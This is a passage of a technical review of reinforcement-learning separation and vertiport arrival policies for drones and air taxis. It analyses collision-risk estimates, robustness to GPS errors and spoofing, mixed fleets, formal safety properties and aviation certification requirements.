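The estimates also depend heavily on the last layer of protection. The simulations did not count collisions directly. They counted approaches within 150 metres and multiplied:

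estimated collisions = NMACs × 0.005038 × 0.005

The first factor is the chance that an NMAC becomes a collision, which the researchers measured in simulated traffic with no intervention. The second is the share of NMACs that an onboard collision avoidance system fails to prevent, which they assumed to be 0.5%. With these two factors, the target of 0.94 allows about 37,000 NMACs in 100,000 flight hours before that system acts, or about one every 2.7 flight hours.

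Collision avoidance may not do so well in converging traffic, such as arrivals at a vertiport. In *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Roux, Perotto and Picard (2025) built a simplified, horizontal version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for large drones. It chooses turns from a table of costs calculated for two aircraft. They placed aircraft around a circle, all heading for the centre, and ran 50,000 simulations for each number of aircraft. There were no NMACs with two aircraft, but with more than three, adding up the costs for each neighbour, as the official specification does, led to more NMACs than turning at random. They conclude that multi-agent learning is needed, but they had not yet trained a policy to show that it would do better.

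### Training in light and heavy traffic

Chen, Evans and colleagues found, as Waltz and colleagues did, that training fails if the traffic is too dense from the start. With six aircraft per window, training converged after 30,000 episodes. With eight, exploration continued for up to 120,000, and with no limit, training ended in a policy dominated by NMACs. They warn that in heavy traffic aircraft can learn to hold in the air indefinitely, or to collide, because a collision ends the penalties for time in flight. They avoided this by limiting the traffic during training.

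They then used a network trained at ten aircraft per window. It met the safety target at seven aircraft per window but not at ten, where the estimate was 23. When demand was heavy and had no limit, the busiest crossing averaged 20 aircraft per window, twice the training density, and the network was hardly better there than having no network.

The estimate depends on more than average density. Under light demand and without a limit, the same crossing had about five aircraft per window on average, and the estimate was 31. Under heavy demand with a strict limit of five, it was 0.90. The likely reason is bunching, since an average of five allows windows with eight or ten. A vertiport operator who controlled only the hourly number of arrivals could miss this bunching.

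More variety in training does not necessarily make a policy safer. When Murthy and colleagues trained a policy on one traffic scenario, it had 0.68 losses of separation on that scenario and 0.94 on new ones. Training on ten scenarios gave 1.15 on those ten and 1.02 on new ones. The gap between training and new scenarios closed because performance worsened on the training scenarios, while results on new ones hardly changed.

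### What carries over to arrival

| Policy | Controls | Airspace | Known about neighbours | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz and colleagues | Heading | Open ring around one pad | Position, speed, heading | Approaches within 100 m and 10 m |
| Brittain and Wei | Speed | Fixed routes | Speed, acceleration, route, distance to go | Aircraft through without a conflict (3 nautical miles) |
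| Brittain and colleagues | Speed, altitude | Stacked helicopter routes | Motion, last action, next five waypoints | NMAC risk ratio |
| Deniz and colleagues | Speed | One merge or crossing | Speed, acceleration, distance to go | Share of conflicts avoided (2 nautical miles) |
| Chen, Evans and colleagues | Speed | Three fixed routes | Speed, heading, distance to go | Estimated collisions per flight hour |
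| Aziz and Wei | Speed | Fixed and random routes | Distance, direction, relative motion | NMACs; time within 5 nautical miles |
| Murthy and colleagues | Altitude | Fixed corridors | Distance, relative altitude, last action | Losses of separation (150 m) |

The safety measures differ too much to rank these policies by their scores. The policies also assume different amounts of shared information. A neighbour's waypoints and distance to go indicate where it intends to fly, but it has to transmit them or file them in advance. Only the networks of Waltz and colleagues and of Aziz and Wei rely solely on what can be inferred from a neighbour's current motion.

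Merging is the closest of these tasks to arrival, and learned speed control did best at it. But aircraft fly on after a merge, while a landing closes the pad for a minute or more. Seven aircraft per 200 seconds is 126 an hour, about twice what a pad with 60-second landings can take. If an operator held arrivals to the pad's rate, traffic would be well below the density at which that learned controller began to fail. The vertiport tests let in about 13 aircraft per 200 seconds, so slowing the inflow might improve safety in them more than retraining the network would. But delaying take-offs to limit the inflow cannot help aircraft already in the air, and Chen, Evans and colleagues note that speed changes in flight disrupt the predicted arrival times on which the limit depends.

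Altitude control is less useful near the pad, because aircraft on separate levels must eventually come down through the same space. They could wait in a stack, but none of these policies learned to do that.

An aircraft needs a long distance to absorb much delay by slowing down. In the vertiport airspace, a drone has 600 metres between the gate and the landing zone, and slowing from 13 to 10 metres per second delays it by only 14 seconds. An air taxi that slows from 57 to 30 metres per second needs 5.7 kilometres to lose 90 seconds, the time between landings in the vertiport tests. With ten aircraft ahead of it, it would have to fly slowly for 57 kilometres, which is longer than many air taxi trips. Speed changes can therefore smooth the flow of arrivals, but aircraft in a long queue must be able to circle or hover. Among the policies in the table, only the vertiport network learned to circle.

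## What happens when positions are wrong or other aircraft behave differently?

A shared policy depends on the positions an aircraft observes being close to the true ones, and on every other aircraft running the same network. Most tests assume both conditions hold, but both are doubtful over a city, where buildings reflect satellite signals and several companies may use one vertiport.

### Why a steady error is worse than random noise

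Waltz and colleagues tested the effect of noise by drawing a new position error for every aircraft each second. Accidents occurred only at the largest setting, a standard deviation of 100 metres. Errors of this kind mostly cancel out, because one second's error may cause a slight turn to the left and the next a slight turn to the right. If each error has a standard deviation of 20 metres, the standard deviation of their average is 11.5 metres over the network's three latest observations, and 5.3 metres over the 14 seconds that an aircraft needs to move 100 metres sideways.

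A steady position error does not cancel out. Suppose one aircraft's satellite receiver places it 60 metres too far from its neighbour, and both aircraft rely on broadcast positions. Both then observe a separation of 160 metres when the true separation is 100 metres, the threshold for an incident. A constant offset leaves speeds and headings correct, so the network's short memory contains no sign of the error.

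If all the aircraft have the same position offset, the distances between them stay correct, but the traffic pattern shifts relative to the pad. With a 60-metre shift, an aircraft that seems to be 250 metres from the centre of the pad may be 190 metres away, inside the landing zone.

Errors of this size are realistic. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) cites errors of 10 to 60 metres from satellite signals reflected between tall buildings. It also cites field experiments in which 5 to 40% of spoofing attacks, which transmit false satellite signals, succeeded. In one type of attack, the spoofer matches the genuine signal, then moves the reported position away slowly enough for the motion to look natural. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial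 Environments* (2025) tests learned drone policies against a simpler error, an offset that stays constant for a whole episode and is small enough to pass the receiver's consistency checks.

### Training against the worst observation

Zongo and colleagues tried to make a policy robust by corrupting its observations during training. Their drones fly two fixed routes that cross and later merge, and the policy controls only speed. At each step, the policy has a probability R of receiving a false observation instead of the true one. In a false observation, each position coordinate may be wrong by up to 60 metres, speed by up to 2 metres per second and heading by up to 5 degrees.

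The training program chooses the false observation with the help of the critic. It calculates the gradient of the critic's estimate of future reward, V, which is how much V would rise or fall with a small change in each input. It then shifts every input by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that lowers V:

false input = true input − maximum error × sign of the gradient

Suppose V rises by 0.004 for each metre added to a neighbour's x coordinate and falls by 0.001 for each metre added to its y coordinate. The program subtracts 60 metres from x and adds 60 metres to y, which lowers V by 60 × 0.004 + 60 × 0.001 = 0.30. One gradient calculation replaces a search through all possible false observations. The result is exact if V is linear over the allowed range. If V curves smoothly, the possible error grows with the square of the maximum shift.

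The false observation with the lowest V generally makes traffic look more dangerous than it is. An attacker who wanted a collision would have more reason to make a nearby aircraft look distant, which this training does not directly cover.

Training has two phases. In the first, a policy learns from accurate observations, and a frozen copy of it becomes the teacher. In the second, a second policy trains with R varying between 0 and 0.5. Its reward depends on the true positions, so it gains nothing by avoiding a conflict that exists only in the false data. Training also penalises this policy for deciding differently on the true and false versions of the same situation, and for departing from the teacher's decisions on accurate data.

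Zongo and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss of performance:

average loss in value ≤ γR / (1 − γ) × Q_max × √(2B)

Here Q_max is the largest size any Q-value can have. B is the average difference between the policy's decisions on true and false observations, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

The limit grows in proportion to R, but it is too loose to serve as a safety guarantee. With γ at 0.99, R at 0.35 and B at 0.01, it allows a loss of 4.9 × Q_max. Two values between −Q_max and Q_max cannot differ by more than 2 × Q_max, so the limit excludes no possible loss. Reducing it to a tenth of Q_max would require B to be about 0.000004, and Zongo and colleagues give no measured value for B. The limit applies to total reward, not to the number of collisions.

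Zongo and colleagues ran 100 simulated episodes at each level of corruption and counted an NMAC when two drones came within 100 metres of each other. The policy trained only on accurate data had almost no NMACs until about 25% of observations were false, while the robust policy stayed near zero up to about 35%. At 95%, the robust policy had about 5 NMACs per episode, compared with about 18 for the other policy. The robust policy relied on both penalties. Without the teacher penalty, it had many NMACs even on accurate data, and with only the teacher penalty, its performance dropped sharply once more than half of the observations were false.

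These tests still draw each error independently. With 35% of observations false, the chance of ten false observations in a row is about one in 36,000. A spoofer who has captured a receiver can falsify every observation. Zongo and colleagues expect their method's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. They also did not compare it with adding random noise during training, so the benefit of the gradient calculation is unknown.

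An error's effect depends on more than its persistence. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, a study of correcting observations in flight, Zongo and Wei (2026) exposed a policy trained on accurate data to a continuous error that hides danger. NMACs rose from 0.02 per episode to 0.67, a large increase but far below the 18 in the first study. False alarms may disrupt this kind of traffic more than hidden danger does, but the comparison is uneven because Zongo and Wei also kept headings accurate.

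### When an aircraft misreports its arrival time

Position errors can also be deliberate, because the operator of an aircraft waiting to land has a motive to misreport. *Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies a vertiport coordinator that asks each aircraft when it will arrive. The coordinator orders the aircraft by reported arrival time, then assigns landing times that keep them far enough apart while minimising the sum of the squared differences between assigned and reported times.

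Suppose aircraft A is due at 300 seconds, aircraft B is due at 345, and landings must be 90 seconds apart. If both report their true times, the coordinator assigns 277.5 and 367.5, so each shifts by 22.5 seconds. If B instead reports 301, the coordinator assigns 255.5 and 345.5, so B lands half a second after its true due time and A has to land 44.5 seconds early.

Independent surveillance, such as radar, limits this gain because the coordinator can estimate each arrival time itself and discard any report that differs from its estimate by more than the known surveillance error. If that error is at most 10 seconds and the estimate for B is exact, the earliest arrival time the coordinator will accept from B is 335. The coordinator then assigns 272.5 and 362.5, and the lie saves B 5 seconds instead of 22.

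False reports with smaller errors still pass the check, so Im and colleagues added a second defence. For each aircraft, the coordinator considers both the shift from the reported time and the largest shift that the surveillance data allow. A trust weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the report counts. In 1,000 simulated scenarios with five aircraft, two of which could send false reports, the average sums of squared shifts were as follows.

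| Reports | Coordinator that believes all reports | Coordinator with both defences |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft lie to cause the most disruption | 8.18 | 6.08 to 6.60 |
| All honest | 5.50 | 5.80 to 6.11 |

The range covers three settings of the trust weights, two of which partly misidentified the aircraft that might lie. When the two aircraft lied for their own benefit rather than to disrupt, the defences reduced the cost by only 3 to 5%.

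Im and colleagues estimate that the defences reduce the average cost if malicious reporting occurs more than 14 to 23% of the time. It would hopefully be far rarer at a working vertiport, so the better argument for the defences is that they protect against a rare but severe attack. In the worst 5% of the malicious scenarios, they cut the cost from 25.6 to between 20.5 and 21.8.

All of these effects are schedule changes. The model assumes that every aircraft arrives at its assigned time, so a lie can waste time but cannot bring two aircraft too close together.

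### The same lie with no coordinator

The vertiport system of Waltz and colleagues uses a nearest-first rule rather than reported arrival times. The rule depends on positions, which the aircraft may learn from each other's broadcasts, and a broadcast position can be falsified too. Aircraft circling the pad are all at similar distances from it. If ten are between 480 and 520 metres away, one that reports itself 40 metres closer than it is will be first or tied for first. In dense traffic, where the average time in the airspace exceeded 1,000 seconds, that could save it many minutes.

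A transmitter on the ground could do more harm by broadcasting the position of a false aircraft 201 metres from the pad. Waiting aircraft stay outside the 200-metre landing zone, so the false one would nearly always be the nearest. Under the published rule it would hold the entrance signal indefinitely, and no real aircraft would land. This attack would violate liveness without causing any loss of separation. A time limit on the signal would help, but the transmitter could then broadcast a new identity.

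Aircraft can check a reported position against the strength of the signal that carries it. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to Remote ID, the unencrypted and unauthenticated position broadcast that US rules require of drones. In open air, halving the distance makes a signal about 6 decibels stronger. If a drone reports that it is 400 metres away but its signal is 6 decibels stronger than expected, it is probably about 200 metres away.

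One receiver can detect such a mismatch, but locating the transmitter takes at least four, because its three coordinates and its power are all unknown. In Webb and colleagues' design, a ground station combines the readings and broadcasts an area to avoid, while each drone still plans its own path. In simulation, this led to fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than planning as if every broadcast were correct.

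The vertiport aircraft do not exchange readings and have no ground station to combine them. Equipping only some aircraft with independent sensors could make matters worse. Those that detected a false position would ignore it when working out which aircraft was nearest, while the others would include it, and the two groups could disagree about whose turn it was. Decentralised steering can work with a shared surveillance service, as in Webb and colleagues' design, but the aircraft would then depend on that service for the landing order.

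### Two companies with different policies

Aircraft with accurate positions can still conflict if they follow different policies. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two delivery companies with ten drones each near Dallas. The four routes, each about 10.3 kilometres long, had two merges and an intersection. The policies controlled only speed, and each company used either fixed rules or a network it trained on its own drones' experience. The stronger drones could fly at 45 metres per second and detect others at 1,000 metres, compared with 30 metres per second and 750 metres for the weaker ones.

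The table gives average NMACs (approaches within 100 metres) per episode and average mission times.

| Policies, A and B | Drones, A and B | NMACs within a company | NMACs between companies | Minutes, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, rules | Strong, weak | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.88, 7.13 |
| Learned, learned | Strong, weak | 0.05 | 0.15 | 7.23, 8.94 |
| Learned, rules | Strong, weak | 0.001 | 0.005 | 6.58, 7.60 |
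| Rules, rules | Strong, strong | 0.23 | 0.30 | 5.05, 5.05 |
| Learned, learned | Strong, strong | 0.04 | 0.26 | 7.42, 7.54 |
| Learned, rules | Strong, strong | 0.01 | 0.13 | 5.46, 5.02 |

With equal drones, replacing both sets of rules with learned policies removed most NMACs within each company but hardly changed the number between companies. The safest combination in both groups was one learned policy and one set of rules. The rules stayed fixed during training, so the learned policy could adapt to predictable behaviour.

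Sharifi and colleagues conclude from the shorter missions of the company with stronger drones that the outcome favours it, but mission time is a poor measure of fairness here. At top speed and with no other traffic, the stronger drones would need 3.8 minutes for the route and the weaker ones 5.7, so much of the gap may come from the drones themselves. In a cleaner comparison, between equal drones with different policies, the learned fleet took 26 seconds longer than the rule-based one. This is consistent with the learned fleet giving way more often, but the study does not report which drone went first at each merge.

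If learned fleets do give way to fixed ones, a company could gain by not adapting. The rule-based fleet took no longer when it shared the airspace with a learned fleet, averaging 5.02 minutes compared with 5.05 when both companies used rules.

The two learned policies had also trained together for 2,500 episodes. A company that brings an already trained network to a vertiport would not have been able to train it with the other policies in use there.

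### An aircraft that circles the other way

Waltz and colleagues did not test clockwise and anticlockwise networks together, so what would happen is an inference that needs testing.

Suppose ten aircraft are circling the pad clockwise at a radius of 500 metres, evenly spaced and flying at 13 metres per second. An eleventh arrives using a network trained from a different seed, with which aircraft normally circle anticlockwise. It may still join the flow if its network learned to follow the surrounding traffic. But if the network learned to keep the pad on its left, the aircraft will turn against the flow and meet an oncoming aircraft every 12 seconds.

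When two aircraft approach each other around the same circle at equal speed, the straight-line forecast in the observation correctly predicts a closest approach of zero metres, so there would be clear warning of the conflict. However, the aircraft have no agreed side on which to pass. If only one moves aside, it needs about 14 seconds to move 100 metres sideways, and the next oncoming aircraft would arrive before it had finished avoiding the first. If both turn away to opposite sides, they need about 10 seconds, but if they turn towards the same side, they remain in conflict.

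The eleventh aircraft could avoid the flow by circling further out, at 650 metres. It would pass an oncoming aircraft, 150 metres away, about every 14 seconds, while new arrivals entered through the gates ahead of it. When its entrance signal came on, it would have to cross the flow. If it flew straight towards the pad through the exact middle of a gap, and the other aircraft held their course, it would come within about 111 metres of the aircraft on either side. With more than 11 aircraft on the circle, the gaps would be too small to cross without an incident.

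*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes cross-play, the usual test of whether separately trained agents can work together, as pairing agents from different training runs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) arranges the joint score of every pair in a grid, where low scores reveal incompatible conventions. Waltz and colleagues trained ten networks, enough to fill a ten-by-ten grid.

Cross-play between seeds may also indicate how networks from different companies would interact. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compared 11 implementations of coordination algorithms and found that agents coordinated as well across implementations as within one. This may not hold for the vertiport networks, because those algorithms aim at coordination with unfamiliar partners and the vertiport training does not. Companies would probably also choose different rewards and observations.

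A simpler experiment would isolate the effect of direction. Researchers could mirror the tested network without retraining it, by reversing the sign of every angle it observes and of the turn it outputs. They could test one mirrored aircraft among 11 ordinary ones, then six of each, and compare incidents and waiting times with those of a uniform fleet.

If the mirrored aircraft caused incidents, the vertiport could prescribe a direction and require companies to penalise the opposite direction in training. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) used such a penalty to train two robot policies from the same initial network, one to keep left and the other to keep right.

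However, a prescribed direction would not resolve every encounter. Before the penalty was added, the robots passed on the right when identical but on the left when their sizes and speeds differed. Aircraft at the vertiport also differ in speed and have to overtake each other, so even if they all circled clockwise, separately trained networks could still have learned to overtake on different sides.

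## What must be shown before such a policy can be certified?

A regulator cannot check a convention that exists only in a network's weights, such as which side to overtake on. An applicant first has to state what the traffic must always do, precisely enough that a single flight could prove the statement false.

### Six properties

The formulas below use the limits of Waltz and colleagues' vertiport. Dᵢⱼ(t) is the distance between aircraft i and j at time t, and dᵢ(t) is the distance of aircraft i from the centre of the vertiport, both in metres. Aircraft i enters at time aᵢ and lands at time ℓᵢ. Bᵢ(t) is the energy left in its battery, and B* is the reserve it must keep.

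| Property | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | No two aircraft ever come within 100 metres of each other | Dᵢⱼ(t) ≥ 100 for all i ≠ j and all t |
| Exclusive landing zone | At most one aircraft is in the zone at any time | the number of aircraft with dᵢ(t) ≤ 200 is 0 or 1 for all t |
| Containment | Every aircraft stays in the terminal airspace until it lands | dᵢ(t) ≤ 800 for aᵢ ≤ t ≤ ℓᵢ |
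| Timely landing | Every aircraft lands before its energy falls below the reserve | for every i, ℓᵢ exists and Bᵢ(ℓᵢ) ≥ B* |
| Bounded degradation | Under each fault f on an agreed list, separation stays above a stated minimum | if f is present, Dᵢⱼ(t) ≥ D_f for all i ≠ j and all t |
| Handover | When an aircraft leaves its declared conditions, a fallback takes over within δ seconds, from a state it can handle | if the conditions fail at t, the fallback has control at some s ≤ t + δ, and the state at s is in R |

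R is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe.

The published reward covers only part of this list. It has no term for energy, faults or a fallback, and its airspace penalty starts at 1,000 metres although the airspace ends at 800. The landing zone also reopens on a 60-second timer, so it stays exclusive only if every landing finishes within that time. If an aircraft broke down on the pad, it would still be there when the next one received its signal.

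The timely landing property is testable because it has a deadline. An aircraft that reaches its reserve while still in the air refutes it. Without the deadline, the property would be "every aircraft eventually lands", which no finite test can refute, because an aircraft still circling after an hour might land in the next minute.

Keeping degradation bounded reduces capacity. If every reported position may be wrong by up to e metres, the true distance between two aircraft can be up to 2e metres less than the observed distance. Aircraft that must stay 100 metres apart then have to keep an observed distance of at least 100 + 2e metres, so fewer fit on a circle around the pad.

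| Largest position error | Observed distance needed | Aircraft that fit on a 500-metre circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100 m | 31 |
| 10 m | 120 m | 26 |
| 20 m | 140 m | 22 |
| 60 m | 220 m | 14 |

Reflected satellite signals can cause 60-metre errors, and with errors that large an operator would have to either halve the traffic on that circle or accept a smaller D_f. Other faults need their own limits. If a neighbour's signal drops out for five seconds while two aircraft fly towards each other, each at 16 metres per second, they close by 160 metres.

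A fallback must also take control while the aircraft are far enough apart, or it may work perfectly and still fail to prevent a breach. Suppose two aircraft meet head-on at 13 metres per second each, and a fallback on one of them turns it away at the maximum five degrees per second while the other flies straight on. To pass at least 100 metres apart, they must be about 355 metres apart when the turn begins. Each second of delay adds 26 metres to that distance, so with a five-second handover, the system must detect the problem by the time they are about 485 metres apart.

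### What the policy may assume

No policy can satisfy these properties in all circumstances. If an aircraft enters the airspace 50 metres from another, separation has already failed before the network acts. A usable requirement therefore has the form "if A holds, then G holds", where G is the list of properties and A is a list of assumptions about the traffic, the sensors and the weather.

For the timely landing property to hold, A has to include a limit on arrivals, and somebody outside the aircraft has to enforce it. Suppose each arriving aircraft has enough energy to fly for 20 minutes before it reaches its reserve, and the pad takes one aircraft every 90 seconds. If 13 aircraft arrive together, the last can land just in time. If 14 arrive together, at least one will reach its reserve before it can land, however well they steer.

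Each assumption leaves some of the work to another system, which gives that system a safety role. For example, the gate check gives a safety role to the service that controls the inflow.

### A penalty is not a prohibition

Three formulas show how far the training objective is from the separation property.

What training maximises: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

What a probabilistic requirement would limit: P( Dᵢⱼ(t) < 100 for some i, j and t ) ≤ p

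What the separation property demands: Dᵢⱼ(t) ≥ 100 for all i ≠ j and all t

Under the published weights, the proximity penalty jumps by 2.14 points a second when the nearest aircraft crosses the 100-metre line. The penalty for turning as sharply as possible is 0.29 points a second. On these two terms alone, one second of breach carries the same penalty as 7.5 seconds of hard turning. Moving 100 metres sideways at the maximum rate takes 14 seconds and adds a penalty of 4.0 points, so a policy that needs this manoeuvre to avoid a one-second breach scores higher by accepting the breach.

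With more warning, the reward favours safe behaviour. An aircraft turning at half the maximum rate needs about 19 seconds to move 100 metres sideways, but the comfort penalty is only about 0.35 points. The reward may favour a breach when the aircraft cannot detect the conflict in advance, which is the case a certifier worries about most.

A good average return doesn't bound the probability of a breach either. With γ at 0.99, a one-second breach 1,000 seconds after entry lowers the return measured at entry by about 0.0001 points. So two policies could have nearly the same return even if one regularly lets aircraft come too close late in a long wait.

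Some training methods add an explicit limit on breaches, for example an average of at most 0.001 seconds of breach per flight. This is closer to a requirement, but because it is an average, a policy can meet it with either a one-second breach in one flight per thousand or a 1,000-second breach in one flight per million. A limit checked on simulated flights also holds only as far as the simulation resembles real traffic.

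### Two aircraft, one turn to land

An exclusive landing zone and timely landing both depend on the rule that decides which aircraft lands next, so even perfect steering would not ensure them. If each aircraft calculates for itself whether it is the nearest, small position errors can give two aircraft the same turn.

Suppose each of two aircraft estimates both distances to the pad, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The estimated difference between the distances then has a standard deviation of σ√2. The chance that one aircraft ranks the pair correctly is

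q = Φ( gap / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the gap is the true difference in distance. Both aircraft claim the turn if the nearer one is right and the farther one is wrong, which has probability q(1 − q). The chance that neither claims it is the same.

| Gap between the two aircraft | Both claim, σ = 3 m | Both claim, σ = 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 22% | 25% |
| 20 m | 0.0001% | 18% |
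| 100 m | practically never | 0.02% |

Small differences in distance are normal around a busy pad. If ten aircraft are at random distances between 480 and 520 metres from the pad, the distances of the nearest two differ by 3.6 metres on average. Near-ties would then occur at most landings.

When neither aircraft claims the turn, the pad stays idle until they check again a second later. When both claim it, both turn inwards, and only the proximity penalty discourages them from entering the zone at the same time. If a claim stays valid until the aircraft lands, one second of disagreement is enough to send both inwards.

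Better sensors would make aircraft disagree less often about the traffic order, but shared data would solve the problem more directly. If every aircraft ranks the traffic from the same set of broadcast positions, they all get the same order, even when some positions are wrong. Lost or late messages would still cause disagreement, so a safe design would need an acknowledgement from the other aircraft or a single signal from the ground. Either change would reduce the independence that motivated the decentralised design.

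### An aircraft that never gets its turn

The nearest-first rule has a second flaw, which remains even when positions are accurate. Suppose an aircraft is circling 600 metres from the pad, and the pad takes one aircraft every 90 seconds. A newcomer enters every 90 seconds, always 30 seconds before the next signal. If it flies inwards at 13 metres per second, it is 410 metres from the pad when the signal comes, and it lands first. The next newcomer does the same 90 seconds later, and the circling aircraft keeps waiting for as long as newcomers arrive this way.

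In this example, arrivals exactly match the pad's capacity, yet one aircraft waits forever while all the others land within minutes. A trained aircraft without the signal receives no reward for flying inwards, so real newcomers might stay farther out, but the rule does not limit how long an aircraft can wait. The vertiport tests could not have revealed endless waiting, because inflow stopped after at most 30 aircraft and the remaining aircraft then moved up the queue.

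A small change to the rule would bound the wait. Rank the aircraft by

distance to the pad − w × time since entry

and let the lowest value land next. Waiting aircraft are between 200 and 800 metres from the pad, so their distances differ by at most 600 metres. With w at 1 metre per second, an aircraft that enters more than 600 seconds after another can never land before it. If an aircraft finds ten others waiting, and newcomers enter every 90 seconds, at most seven of those newcomers can go ahead of it. Its signal comes after no more than 17 landings, or about 26 minutes.

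First come, first served lowers the limit to 15 minutes in the same situation, but more often sends a distant aircraft in past closer ones. Neither rule accounts for energy, so an operator would have to compare the longest possible wait with the smallest charge it accepts at the gate, or let a low battery override the order.

### How rare a failure has to be

Aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each failure according to how severe its effects would be. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done so for eVTOLs in a special condition first issued in 2019 and its accompanying guidance. The strictest category covers aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas.

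| Severity of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D |

A mid-air collision is catastrophic. In this category, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The FAA's criteria for Joby's aircraft also require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable.

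The published arrival tests fall far short of the catastrophic limit. Judging by the waiting times, the runs with at least 20 aircraft and no gate check total very roughly 570 flight hours. Eight of those runs had an accident, which is about one per 70 flight hours, or some 14 million times the limit. The tests count any approach within 10 metres as an accident, so not all of them would have been collisions, but that changes the comparison very little.

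The target used in Chen, Evans and colleagues' study of traffic limits, 0.94 collisions per 100,000 flight hours, is also far more lenient. It equals 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 9,400 times the catastrophic limit, although the target counts all collisions in general aviation and the limit applies to a single failure of an aircraft's systems. Meeting the target does not show that a policy meets the requirements for passenger certification.

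The policy need not meet the safety requirement alone if other layers of protection prevent some collisions. If an onboard collision avoidance system failed to prevent only 0.5% of the collisions that the separation policy would otherwise cause, the policy could be allowed to cause up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions an hour. This allowance is valid only if the two layers fail independently. If both use the same broadcast positions, one false position can make both fail. Two aircraft using the same network are not independent safeguards either.

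The numbers also fit hardware better than software. Motors and sensors break at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, and the same inputs produce the same error every time, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur. If a policy always turns the wrong way in some situation, and that situation comes up once in 1,000 flight hours, the failure rate is 10⁻³ per hour. Testing alone would take billions of flight hours to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so for conventional software, regulators ask for evidence of how carefully the developer built it rather than a measured failure rate. The letters in the table determine how much evidence is required.

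### Why tracing requirements to code breaks down

The main software standard is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), which has 71 objectives at level A. Developers break each requirement down into more detailed ones and then into code, and they must be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. The tests must execute all the code and show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome on its own.

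A requirement might be "turn away if another aircraft will pass within 100 metres in the next 60 seconds". In conventional software, a reviewer can find the line that compares the predicted distance with 100. If that line compares it with 10, the reviewer sees the mistake.

A trained network has no such line, and no individual weight encodes the 100-metre limit. An LSTM with 64 inputs and 64 stored values contains 4 × 64 × (64 + 64 + 1) = 33,024 weights, and the vertiport network has two LSTMs plus ordinary layers. A developer could trace all these weights to "keep the aircraft apart", but that trace wouldn't help anyone find an error.

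Test coverage also becomes uninformative, because the program that runs the network multiplies and adds the same weights whatever the traffic. One simulated second with a few neighbouring aircraft can execute almost every line, so a developer could reach full coverage without ever testing a conflict.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to developers training a model on data instead of writing code to meet requirements. The older standards still apply to the processor, the operating system and the program that runs the network, but they do not show whether the network's trained behaviour is correct.

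Their test case, the collision avoidance system ACAS X, is easier to check than an arrival policy. ACAS X looks up its advice in a precalculated table that is too large for current certified avionics, so researchers compress the table with a neural network. The compression introduces errors, but developers can find them by comparing the network's output with the table, which holds the intended answer for every entry. Werner and colleagues report that a hybrid design called Safety Net saves memory while keeping the data correct. The vertiport policy has no table of correct turns. Developers can check it only against the properties themselves, which describe whole flights of many aircraft rather than individual turns.

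### Learning assurance

EASA replaces line-by-line tracing with learning assurance. This covers everything a developer does to find and correct errors in the learning process, until there is sufficient confidence that the trained component performs as required. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements leading down to code on one side and tests leading back up on the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes the process W-shaped.

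In supervised learning, a network learns from examples with known answers, and much of the certification work is showing that those examples are correct, complete and representative of what the system will meet. Good performance on held-out examples is weak evidence unless the developer has shown this.

Reinforcement learning has no dataset at the start. The vertiport policy generated its own two million steps of experience, which depended on how it was flying at the time. As it improved, it met fewer close conflicts and so generated less new data on escaping them. An assessor would therefore have to examine the simulator, the reward, the curriculum, the choice of which aircraft's experience to store, and the random seed, since these produced the data. A certificate could cover only one fixed set of weights, and test results from one seed do not carry over to a policy trained with another.

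*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing assurance method for machine learning, to reinforcement learning. The result, AMLAS-RL, is an iterative process for building a structured argument that a system with a reinforcement learning component is safe. The worked example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding. This is a useful start, but the example has no equivalent of the other aircraft at a vertiport, whose behaviour changes whenever someone retrains the shared network.

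### Declaring where the policy works

An assurance argument needs a boundary, and EASA uses two. The operational domain describes the conditions in which the whole system will operate. The operational design domain (ODD) describes, in more detail, the conditions under which the learned component must work as intended. (In the car industry, "operational design domain" usually refers to the whole system, so the same words can mean different things in different documents.)

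Werner and colleagues explain that the ODD must give the range and distribution of each parameter. Developers use the ODD to judge whether their data are complete, estimate how well the model will generalise, and define what the component does when an input falls outside it. EASA also expects them to trace ODD parameters back to those of the operational domain where they can.

Nobody has published an ODD for the vertiport policy, but the descriptions of its training and tests supply a first draft.

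| Condition | In training | In the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the airspace | 3 to 25 | up to about 25 at once |
| Entry point | anywhere on the edge | four gates |
| Heading on entry | 20° to 45° away from the pad | up to 20° away from the pad |
| Time in the airspace | up to 250 s | over 1,000 s on average with 30 aircraft |
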